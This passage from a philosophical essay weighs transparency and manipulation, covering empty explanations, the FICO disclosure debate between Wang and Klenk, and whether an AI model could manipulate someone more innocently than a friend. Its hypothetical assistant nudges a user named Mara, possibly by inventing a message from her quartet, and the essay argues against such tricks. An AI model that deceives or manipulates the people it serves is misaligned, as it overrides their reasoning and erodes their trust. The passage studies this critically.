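Even if the insurer does explain itself, it could choose its explanation for the impression it makes. *Transparency* (2017) warns that a company might offer an empty explanation to soothe its users, and cites a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library copying machine. People let someone with a few pages to copy jump the line almost as often when she gave an empty reason (that she had to make copies) as when she gave a real one.

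Accurate explanations can raise the same worry. In *Transparency as Manipulation* (2022), Wang discusses the FICO score, which most American lenders use to judge borrowers. FICO publishes what the score rewards, such as paying bills on time. Wang argues that this disclosure manipulates people by exploiting their vulnerabilities, so that they come to accept the standards as natural and stop asking whether the system is fair.

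In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) rejects this argument but thinks its conclusion can be right. Klenk argues that following norms is a normal human tendency rather than a special weakness, and that if the credit system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone explained it. Klenk sees manipulation as indifference to people's reasons, so whether the company is manipulating people depends on why it chose its way of explaining. Making a video to win their favor would be manipulative, but making the same video because videos help people understand the score would not.

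This has the odd result that two identical and equally informative videos can differ in whether they are manipulative. Klenk accepts something close to this, since he holds that transparency aimed at some other end is still manipulative even if it happens to reveal reasons. One may prefer to say that the second company has bad motives but hasn't wronged its customers. Either way, a disclosure can't prove that it was made in good faith. The argument doesn't favor secrecy, though, and Klenk himself finds it hardly conceivable that silence about an unequal system would be better. An accurate account of how the insurer's app determines when to recommend a scan gives a journalist or a regulator something to check, whatever the insurer's reason for publishing it.

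### Could a machine be a more innocent manipulator?

A defender of AI might say that Mara is better off with a machine than with Ilan, because the machine may feel no contempt for her, has no selfish reason to want her to play, and may know far more about what makes her happy.

Raz objected to what manipulation expresses by convention, so a company that decides to trick its users can still express contempt through software that feels none. But the conventions for machines are unsettled, and people may come to find a chatbot's tricks less insulting than a friend's. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew what the chatbot was trying to do reported hardly any anger, although they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They seem to have treated the chatbot as an instrument and held the campaign responsible.

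On the Kantian view, including Renzo's, the company uses Mara's reasoning to produce a result the company has chosen, whether a person or a machine carries out the manipulation. Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice does not obviously apply to software without a character, but it does apply to designers who are reckless about how their product gets results. A machine that feels no contempt may also lack the shame that would help stop Ilan from forging a second message.

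The assistant may have no selfish motives, but its makers want subscriptions, and the insurer wants to pay for fewer scans. Nys and Engelen argue, in a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarize, that there is cause for concern even when designers and users happen to want the same thing, because designers are typically indifferent to what users want. If so, Mara is well served only while her aims and the designers' coincide. A charity or a public health service would be less tempted by profit, but it would still have a budget and targets to meet.

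The claim about knowledge is the most serious. If manipulation is wrong because manipulators misjudge what is good for people, a system that had followed Mara's sleep, moods and habits for years might do her less wrong than a friend who is guessing. But the same knowledge makes it easier to find the trick that will work on her. On Parry's theory, what matters is her permission, and knowing her well doesn't give the company that. If she has a right not to be deceived, as Gibert might say, the system can still violate it however much it knows about her. On Enoch's theory, her evening is still less her own if the best explanation of it is that a system designed to get her playing found the words that would persuade her.

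Knowledge also improves the alternatives to manipulation. If the assistant knows that Mara sleeps better and feels happier after she plays, it can show her the record of the past year. The better its grounds for thinking she should play, the better the reasons it can give her, and the less it should need to invent a message from the quartet.
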